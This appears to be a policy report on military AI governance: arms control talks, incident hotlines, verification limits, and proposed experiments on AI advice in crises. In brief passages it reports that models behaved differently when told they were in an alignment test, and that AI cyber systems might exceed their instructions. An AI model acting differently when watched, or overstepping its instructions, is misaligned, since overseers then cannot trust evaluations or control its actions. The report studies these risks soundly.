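UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. By the middle of their review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

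Governments did not agree to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Instead, a group of experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Supporters of a treaty could also go through the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority could adopt one but couldn't make the United States or Russia join. Discussion of these weapons spread there from Geneva in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

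Even voluntary pledges can fail to attract the strongest military powers. At a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding commitment that affirmed the need for human oversight, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports.

Britain wants to try again through the G20 group of large economies, which it will lead in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact is still a proposal, so it does not bind anyone.

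### Would any of this have helped with the Chinese ship?

Each kind of measure addresses a different step between an AI system's error and a war. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship, which began with a chatbot's false claim about its cargo, is a useful test of what each would prevent.

| Measure | What it could prevent | Effect in the case of the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline after an incident | A government mistakes an accident for an attack | Useful after a boarding, but probably not before |
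| Advance notice of autonomous deployments | A crew mistakes a drone's patrol for an attack | None, because people were going to board the ship |
| Human decision before nuclear use | A nuclear launch that no person ordered | None |
| Disclosure of AI capabilities | A government overestimates a rival's AI and attacks out of fear | None |
| Training and source checks at home | Commanders act on a false claim | Could have stopped the operation before aircraft took off |

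People made every decision in that operation, so it would have satisfied the rule Bessent described. The incident channel wouldn't have helped at first either, because the officers who prepared the boarding didn't know they were dealing with an AI incident. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but they might not have believed the answer, just as Washington didn't believe China's denials about the *Yinhe*.

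The Political Declaration's promise to train users against automation bias is the pledge that most closely addresses the actual error. The United States wrote that promise and still had the near miss. The public doesn't know what training the analyst had received, but the United States could provide such training without China's agreement.

### The Brookings proposals and the trouble with hotlines

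In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese expert each make proposals. Both experts belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises their proposals.

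Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An AI system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes banning AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and adding protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, Arda could apply the phrase to an officer who studies each target for ten minutes, while Belmar could apply it to an officer who has six seconds.

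Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, such as an automatic cyber defence that the other country mistakes for an attack. Officials could use it to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Existing hotlines have a discouraging record. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials won't talk until their top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A hotline that can go unanswered for days would be useless in a cyber exchange that lasts minutes, though it could still help governments settle the dispute afterwards.

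A caller's explanation is also more convincing if the caller can prove it. In the earlier example of an AI intrusion into a port, Arda's explanation barely changed Belmar's estimate of how likely it was that the attack was deliberate. Suppose Arda also shuts down all its other AI agents, and Belmar can see this. If Arda would do this nine times in ten after an accident but only one time in ten after a deliberate attack, Belmar's estimate falls from 33 to about 5 per cent. Governments could therefore agree in advance what each would stop and what records it would hand over after an accident.

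In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, so that US and Chinese officials have a working relationship before a crisis. They draw partly on the example of the two countries' military talks on safety at sea, which have helped the navies discuss dangerous encounters. Politics can interrupt such talks. China cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024.

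Neither China nor the United States has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department already handles AI alongside nuclear weapons. The United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, so a Chinese official may not have one obvious person to call.

### An Incidents at Sea agreement for drones

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other and sometimes collided. In 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers exchanged information about collisions and met every year to review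 problems. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet.

Lauren Kahn proposed a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement in a *Foreign Affairs* article. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises her argument that accidents with autonomous systems are inevitable and that governments need a procedure ready for them. Under her proposal, governments would agree on basic rules and ways to share information now, while armed forces are still adopting the technology.

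The existing rules have a gap for uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) argues that the Russian pilot's behaviour would have broken the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

Closing that gap could be fairly simple, but rules for the drones' behaviour are harder. A captain can read a signal and turn away, but an autonomous boat can do so only if its software recognises the signal, including in bad weather or when an enemy is jamming its sensors. An agreement would also have to settle whom to contact when nobody is aboard. Arda could give Belmar advance notice that its drones will patrol a certain area for three days, so that their arrival isn't a surprise. But this would also show Belmar where to look for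 them, so neither side would give notice of its most secret missions.

Agreed rules can't settle every dispute. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union claimed the waters as its own, while the United States said its ships had a right to cross them. The agreement hadn't resolved that legal dispute, but the collisions led to no fighting, and the two countries agreed on the law the following year.

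Research on the idea is at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. One participant in a workshop on the subject guessed that people had spent more working hours on it that day than in all the years before. CNAS suggests like-minded countries could also adopt rules among themselves first and hope others follow.

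### Why promises about software are hard to check

Nuclear inspectors can check compliance with a treaty by measuring physical objects. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two could look identical from the outside. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this case to show what AI arms control lacks. No instrument can show in advance that an AI system won't do something harmful, and researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet supply evidence that all experts would accept.

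A country can also change its software before an inspector arrives. Suppose Arda has 500 drones and has secretly loaded 10 of them with software that attacks without human approval. An inspector who examines 50 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. But if Arda replaces the software on all 10 the night before the inspection, the chance falls to zero. Arda can then reinstall the banned version when the inspector leaves.

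A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, would help a little. If the fingerprint of the software on a drone matches that of a version the inspector has examined, the file is almost certainly the same. A match doesn't show how the software will behave in battle or whether Arda keeps another version elsewhere. To judge its behaviour, the inspector would need to study the software closely and could then learn which decoys fool it, so Arda has a good reason to refuse even if it is keeping its promise.

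Disclosing capabilities has similar problems. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) notes that AI's capabilities are hard to measure and change very quickly. A test result from January may mislead a rival by June, and a government could submit a weaker model for the test.

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research. Diplomats know how to negotiate limits, but someone first has to define which properties of a model are dangerous and find ways to measure them. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control itself. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Lonergan counts the new dialogue between the United States and China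 as one of these measures.

The case for involving researchers is strong, but better measurements wouldn't be enough to secure an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, even though both countries had decades of experience in counting missiles. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this partly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal.

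Some promises are easier to check because they cover behaviour that other countries can see. Belmar can see whether Arda's drone boat stays 500 metres away, but not whether a person approves its decisions. Belmar could still check a rule about distance if Arda changed the boat's software.

### Does restraint leave a state exposed?

Many governments fear that a limit on military AI would help their enemies. The headline of Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* identifies this fear as the main obstacle. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the German think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik, argues that Western rules on human control aren't strategically defensible by themselves, and calls for commitments that other countries can verify.

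The fear is reasonable when keeping a promise slows a country's response in battle. If Arda waits for a person to approve each counterattack and Belmar secretly doesn't, Arda could lose ships before its officers approve a response. Arda can't inspect Belmar's software, so it has little reason to trust Belmar's promise. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on sabotage instead of trust, but it also depends on noticing when a rival has cheated.

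Other measures would do a country little harm even if its rival cheated. Arda would not weaken its military by answering Belmar's calls, and it wants Belmar to know when an Ardan drone has malfunctioned. Horowitz argues that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a war neither intends, and cites the 2024 nuclear statement as evidence. Perry World House thinks agreement may be easier on questions that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other questions about either.

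A country that trusts its nuclear forces to survive a first strike and retaliate gives up little by promising to keep humans in control of their use. That helps explain why the United States and China could both accept it. The pledge may change little, though, because neither country was known to be planning to give up human control. North Korea would give up more by making the same promise.

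## What research would test these scenarios?

Governments that promise human control of AI systems don't know how often people catch the systems' mistakes, so they can't tell how much protection that control provides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, suggests that officials ask what evidence would support or challenge their concern about a risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time for them to change course.

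### Claims that could turn out to be false

The claim that AI makes war more likely is almost impossible to test, because people who believe it can attribute every year of peace to luck. A narrower claim, such as that false AI summaries mislead military officers, is easier to test. Within weeks, researchers could find that officers who read a false summary misjudge the facts no more often than officers who read only the original documents, which would count against the claim.

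| Scenario | Uncertain link | Observable sign | Suitable method | Result that would lower concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong AI assessment starts a confrontation | Whether staff find the error before anyone acts | Share of false claims that reach a commander | Experiment with planted errors | Teams with AI find as many errors as teams without it |
| Automated forces turn a clash into a war | Whether each side answers with more force than it received | A response ratio above 1 | Joint tests of opposing systems | The ratio stays below 1 in thousands of varied runs |
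| A model talks leaders into using force | Whether its advice changes their choice | Plans become more forceful after the advice | Record choices before and after | Leaders rarely change their plans |
| AI exposes hidden nuclear weapons | Whether tracking survives decoys and jamming | Share of launchers found in exercises | Trials against a country's own forces | Cheap decoys keep many launchers hidden |
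| An AI lead shifts the balance of power | Whether more computing brings much faster military research | Time from an idea to a working device | Controlled trials in laboratories | Ten times the computing gives less than twice the output |
| A declining state attacks | Whether leaders think an attack would stop the decline | Advice that officials give in private | Survey experiments and historical comparison | Officials prefer to catch up or negotiate |
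| People lose control without choosing to | Whether reviewers still change outcomes | Share of wrong recommendations that they reject | Audits of units as workload rises | The share holds steady |

Sceptics and worriers should agree on the last column before anyone collects data. Simple changes greatly reduced a model's escalation, and Elbaum and Panter treated this as a reason for less alarm. The column is meant to allow this kind of inference.

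A scenario happens only if every step in it does, so evidence that one step is unlikely can greatly reduce the estimated risk of the whole scenario. Suppose a path to war has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of all four happening is about 6 per cent. If researchers find that one of the steps has only a 5 per cent chance, the overall chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

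### Twelve questions from OpenAI

In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues listed 12 technical uncertainties they want AI developers to help resolve. They discuss three in detail and leave most of the measuring to later research. The table pairs each question with one possible measurement and the main thing that measurement would miss.

| Question | Possible measurement | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
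| **Force and deterrence** | | |
| When and how will AI speed up militarily useful science? | Give some laboratories a new system early, chosen by lot | Rare breakthroughs and secret work |
| How far will it cut the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks? | Set harmless stand-in tasks with and without AI | Obstacles the stand-in leaves out, such as getting materials |
| What would let it surpass people at strategy and negotiation? | Play experts at games with unfamiliar rules | Politics, where players can change the rules |
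| **National power** | | |
| Will computing capacity become a decisive resource? | Compare similar laboratories with different amounts of it | Advantages that appear only at national scale |
| How much will inference compute affect growth and military strength? | Follow companies before and after a sudden change in supply | Effects that take years |
| How much computing and research does each key ability require? | Train and test a series of larger and larger models | Jumps beyond the largest model |
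| How will costs change? | Track the price of a fixed benchmark score | The cost of the newest abilities |
| **Understanding rivals** | | |
| Can AI work out secrets from public information? | Ask a model trained only on older text to reconstruct secrets since declassified | Secrets of a different kind |
| How well can it turn conflicting reports into good options? | Give analysts and AI the same mix of true and false reports | Tricks the testers didn't think of |
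| How much will it shorten decisions in complex operations? | Time each step from first report to order in an exercise | Whether the faster decision was any good |
| Could a data centre make major discoveries with little visible from outside? | Have one team hide a project while another looks for it | What a foreign spy might learn |
| How well can it predict and influence behaviour? | Score its forecasts and run small persuasion trials with consent | Its effect on a leader in a real crisis |

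Pruet and colleagues also propose two measures of a country's AI resources. One, National Inference Compute, is the sustained rate at which a country can produce useful AI output of a given quality. Analysts usually count this output in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They could estimate a rival's total from chip sales, electricity use and satellite pictures of data centres, though they would miss smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

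Measuring output "of a given quality" is difficult because newer models reach the same benchmark score with less computing. A country's total could therefore rise several-fold in a year without any new chips. The total also doesn't show who controls the computing or whether anyone uses the output well.

Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the moment the capacity is available. Suppose Arda can produce 10 trillion tokens a day but needs 30 days to take over commercial data centres, while Belmar can produce 2 trillion a day and needs one day. After 20 days, Belmar has had 38 trillion tokens for its war effort and Arda has had none. Arda's total catches up on about day 37.

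A government could run a drill to measure how long data centres take to switch to a defence task, by ordering some of them to do it. A planned drill would probably underestimate the delay, since nobody would be bombing the data centres or challenging the order in court. A rival might mistake a drill held during a crisis for preparation for war.

OpenAI employs the paper's authors and sells models to governments and businesses. If governments came to see inference compute as a source of national power, they would probably buy more of it. The paper quotes sceptics, and its questions are worth answering, but people without a stake in the answers should design the tests and hold the data.

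### An experiment on AI advice in a crisis

The closest precedent is CSIS's 2023 crisis games. The researchers randomly split 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, into two groups. One group knew how much AI the rival used and the other didn't. Unknown to the players, the rival's moves followed a script, so everyone faced the same attacks. The games tested how knowing about a rival's AI affected the players, but testing the effect of AI advice would need a different comparison.

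Suppose teams of four officers and officials play Arda's government. Each team receives the same 40 documents about a merchant ship. An intelligence report says that it is carrying missile parts to Belmar. Two duller documents, a port inspection and a crane log, show that the ship unloaded those crates a week ago. The researchers assign each team by lot to one of three kinds of help:

- **No AI:** the team has only the documents.
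- **Accurate AI:** a summary points out that the documents conflict.
- **Subtly wrong AI:** an equally fluent summary repeats the false report and leaves out the conflict.

Half the teams in each of the three groups have 15 minutes to decide and the other half have two hours, making six groups in total. Because the false report is among the documents, the researchers can measure error detection even in teams without AI. A team detects the error if it writes down, before deciding, that the crates may no longer be aboard. Escalation is scored separately, from a request for inspection up to an attack on the ship, because a team might find the error and still board, or miss it and wait.

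The researchers should write both AI summaries in advance, with the same length and expressed confidence, so that the wrong one doesn't sound more certain. The AI should also give correct answers in a few earlier rounds, because participants could too easily reject a wrong answer from a tool that had just failed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with an erratic one.

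A seventh group could receive the false summary but be told that a human analyst wrote it. This would show whether the teams were misled because the summary came from an AI or would have believed any confident summary. Kahn and colleagues made a similar comparison with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who were less prone to bias than similar members of the public. The experiment should therefore use professionals, though the cadets were volunteers and had not yet commanded in war.

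Teams will know whether they have AI, but neither they nor the staff in the room should know whether the AI is accurate. The people scoring the decisions should see records with all mention of the AI removed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) went further by calling both human and AI persuaders "an advisor", without telling participants which they had.

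That study also shows how random assignment can break down. When no human partner turned up within three minutes, the researchers moved the participant to the AI group, which is how 66 of that group's 141 members got there. If people who took part at quiet hours differed from the rest, the groups also differed from each other. The crisis experiment can avoid this problem by randomizing only once a full team is in the room.

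In the final round, each team could write down its decision before the AI's advice appears, and then decide again. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used this method with quiz teams to isolate the effect of the AI's suggestions. But committing to an answer first may protect a team from bad advice, so the earlier rounds should omit this step.

It is also important to test each type of help under different deadlines. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people with a heavy workload averaged about 50 per cent accuracy when instant advice was false, compared with 87 per cent when it was true. But the study compared a fast, less accurate system with a slow, accurate one, so speed and accuracy changed together.

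A single scenario about a ship could give an unrepresentative result, so the researchers should write several scenarios, each with a different planted error, and run each with many teams. No team should play twice, because a team that has found one planted error will look for the next. Another research group should then repeat the experiment in a different country.

Before the first game, the researchers should publish their hypotheses, main outcomes, number of teams and method of analysis. They might predict that teams given wrong AI output will be worse at detecting errors and more likely to escalate, and that both effects will be larger under the short deadline. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and reported whichever looked interesting, they would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result even if the AI had no effect. Publishing the plan first also makes it harder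 to leave an uninteresting result unreported.

Even in a perfect version of the game, a team's actions can't frighten or reassure the scripted rival, and the players know that nobody will die.

### What 21 games can and can't show

Payne's 95 per cent figure for tactical nuclear use comes from 20 of 21 games. Even if the games were independent, that result would be reasonably compatible with any true rate from roughly 77 to 99 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by the standard Wilson method).

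The games weren't independent, because the same three models played all of them. If games between the same pair of models had a correlation of 0.3, the 21 games would hold about as much information as nine independent ones, and the bottom of the interval would fall to about 64 per cent. More games between those models would narrow the interval but provide no evidence about a fourth model.

Even a very large set of answers can have the same problem. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from only 151 scenarios, and answers about the same scenario tend to be alike. They averaged the answers within each scenario and gave every scenario equal weight, because treating every answer as independent would have made them far too confident in their results.

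Experiments with people face a harsher limit because they need many participants. The table shows how many teams the crisis experiment would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The figures are based on the assumption that 70 per cent of teams without AI find the error.

| Share that find the error with wrong AI | Teams in each group | Teams in all six groups | People |
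|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42 | 252 | 1,008 |
| 50% | 93 | 558 | 2,232 |
| 60% | 356 | 2,136 | 8,544 |

Testing whether a short deadline makes the damage worse would take about twice as many teams for an effect of the same size, because researchers would be comparing two differences. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) included 107 experts in one version of the study and 214 in another. Those are large samples for this field, but even 214 is about a fifth of the number required in the top row.

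The CSIS study found no significant difference between its two groups, but with only 29 players it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 80 per cent in the share choosing some option. The players also talked to each other, which made their answers less independent. The result is some evidence against a very large effect, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. League and Dawson complain in War on the Rocks that small runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, and that most of the "analytic" games they reviewed had too few control runs.

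### Near misses, and the errors nobody reports

Wars between major powers are too rare to provide much data, but small AI errors are probably common, and researchers could study those instead. Civil aviation already learns from near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots can report mistakes, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. An analyst whose chatbot misread a ship's cargo could similarly report the question, the chatbot's answer, who noticed the error and how far it had spread by then.

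The number of error reports alone would be misleading, because it might rise if the software got worse, if more people used it, or if users came to trust the reporting system. Researchers would also need the total number of AI-assisted assessments for comparison, and an estimate of the errors nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous.

Independent auditors can estimate how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose staff report 40 errors in a month's assessments. Auditors who haven't seen those reports check the same assessments and find 30 errors, including 12 that staff had reported. The auditors found 12 of the staff's 40 errors, or 30 per cent, so they probably found about 30 per cent of all errors, which puts the total at about 100. Together the two groups found 58, so both missed about 42. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the real number is higher.

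The Federation of American Scientists recommends incident reporting and, for risky military uses, also recommends audit logs and tests of how people work with the software. The main obstacle is fear, because analysts won't report a mistake that could end their careers, and commanders may prefer to have no written record of it.

### Studying units and testing machines together

Studies of real military units could show whether laboratory results hold in practice. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. This comparison is about output, and researchers would also want to know how many errors a team of 20 catches compared with a team of 2,000.

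An army that can't install new software everywhere at once could choose at random which units get it first. The units still waiting would then provide a fair comparison. The army could also test whether targeting units notice errors by planting some during exercises, where a missed error can't kill anyone. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check that screeners are paying attention.

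Access to records would settle some disputes, such as how long Israeli officers spent checking each person the Lavender system had marked. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Timestamps could show how long each check took, but not how carefully the reviewer thought about it.

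Researchers would need to test the flash-war scenario with two systems together, since each may behave well alone. They could run opposing automated forces in a simulator thousands of times, varying the weather, distance and quality of communications, and measure how strongly each side responds. CSIS pointed out that claims about such escalation had been based on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games.

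Testers would need many runs to detect rare failures. If 300 runs produce no runaway escalation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without runaway escalation. Because rivals keep their software secret, testers would also have to use allies' systems or build a range of imitation opponents.

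### Science, history, models and forecasts

Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. A fair trial would give some laboratories, chosen at random, ten times as much AI computing as others. It would count devices that pass an independent test, because counting published papers would reward laboratories for writing more. The trial could help show whether ten times the computing gives about twice the output or five times. But a serious device can take years to develop, and the AI in the trial would be obsolete by then, so researchers should also repeat some shorter tasks with each new generation of models.

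History offers better evidence about preventive war, provided that researchers include cases where a country considered attacking but didn't. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. American officials in the early 1960s and Soviet officials in 1969 considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but neither country did. Studying only the attacks would make fear of a rival's new technology look far more dangerous than it is. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke write that earlier historical work on military technology reasoned by analogy and neglected to examine military AI itself.

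Formal models can show which unknown matters most. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* breaks down the chance that a smaller war directly draws in great powers and becomes a war between them into factors, including the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that efforts to calm things down fail. If these three chances are 10, 30 and 10 per cent, their product is 0.3 per cent.

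Suppose AI reduces the success rate of efforts to calm a crisis from 90 to 80 per cent. The failure rate then doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, which also doubles the risk. Researchers who use this model should therefore put more effort into studying how crises end than a ten-point change might suggest. But the model can't supply these numbers, and if researchers guess them, the results will also be guesses, however precise they look.

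Forecasts of rare events are similarly hard to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a great-power war at 2 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.2 per cent. Ten years of peace would do little to show which is more accurate, because the first forecaster gave such a decade an 82 per cent chance and the second gave it 98 per cent. Forecasters can build a useful record by predicting earlier steps in the path, such as whether an armed force will publicly admit by a certain date that AI caused a friendly-fire death.

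### Secrecy, new models and dangerous findings

Armed forces will keep many of the necessary records secret. Researchers with security clearances could study them, but they should agree beforehand which figures will be made public, such as the share of planted errors that staff caught. Otherwise a ministry can classify the bad results and publish only the good ones. METR's review of Anthropic shows what can go wrong when the organisation being studied decides what to remove from the report.

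Models may change faster than researchers can study them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 between experiments because the older model had been withdrawn. The Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting new models, so a one-year study of a particular model would be finished long after the decision to adopt it. A small set of automatic tests can give a first answer within days. Experiments on how people respond to wrong advice should stay useful for longer, since people change more slowly than software.

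Models that notice a test may behave better than they would in ordinary use. For example, telling models that they were in an alignment test made them much less willing to start a simulated war. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as when Anthropic's models treated real companies' systems as part of an exercise. Testers can ask a separate model to tell their prompts from real ones. If it does no better than chance, the prompts at least contain no obvious clue. Testers can also compare a model's answers in tests with records of its ordinary use.

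Some findings would help an attacker, such as a list of the false claims that officers most often miss, which could be used to deceive them. Researchers could publish the overall rate at which officers miss false claims and keep the examples for the people who write the training. Results from tracking trials are harder to handle. A government that finds its missile launchers easy to locate should fix the weakness before telling anyone, but if it publishes only reassuring results, others will eventually infer that the unpublished ones are bad.

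### Which studies should come first?

Near-miss reporting and audits with planted errors should start now. Armed forces already use these systems, so evidence is lost whenever a mistake goes unrecorded, and a government can act without a rival's agreement. The results would be useful immediately, because a unit that learns it misses half of its software's errors can hire more reviewers or slow down.

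A smaller version of the crisis experiment should come next. Most of the promises about military AI rely on a person noticing when the machine is wrong, so researchers should measure how often that happens. They could begin with the short deadline and compare only teams given wrong AI advice with teams given no AI. Detecting a fall in error detection from 70 to 40 per cent would take 84 teams, or 336 people. Pilot studies can be much cheaper. *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis, put participants in a crisis like Petrov's. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for scaling up similar experimental wargames, and for paying more attention to changes in information and deadlines than to fully autonomous "killer robots".

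Joint tests of automated forces are less urgent while people still choose most counterattacks, but they must come before anyone automates those decisions, because once that happens each side will have a reason not to change its software. Measuring AI's effect on science will take the longest, but it needs to begin early, while some laboratories still work without AI and can serve as a comparison.
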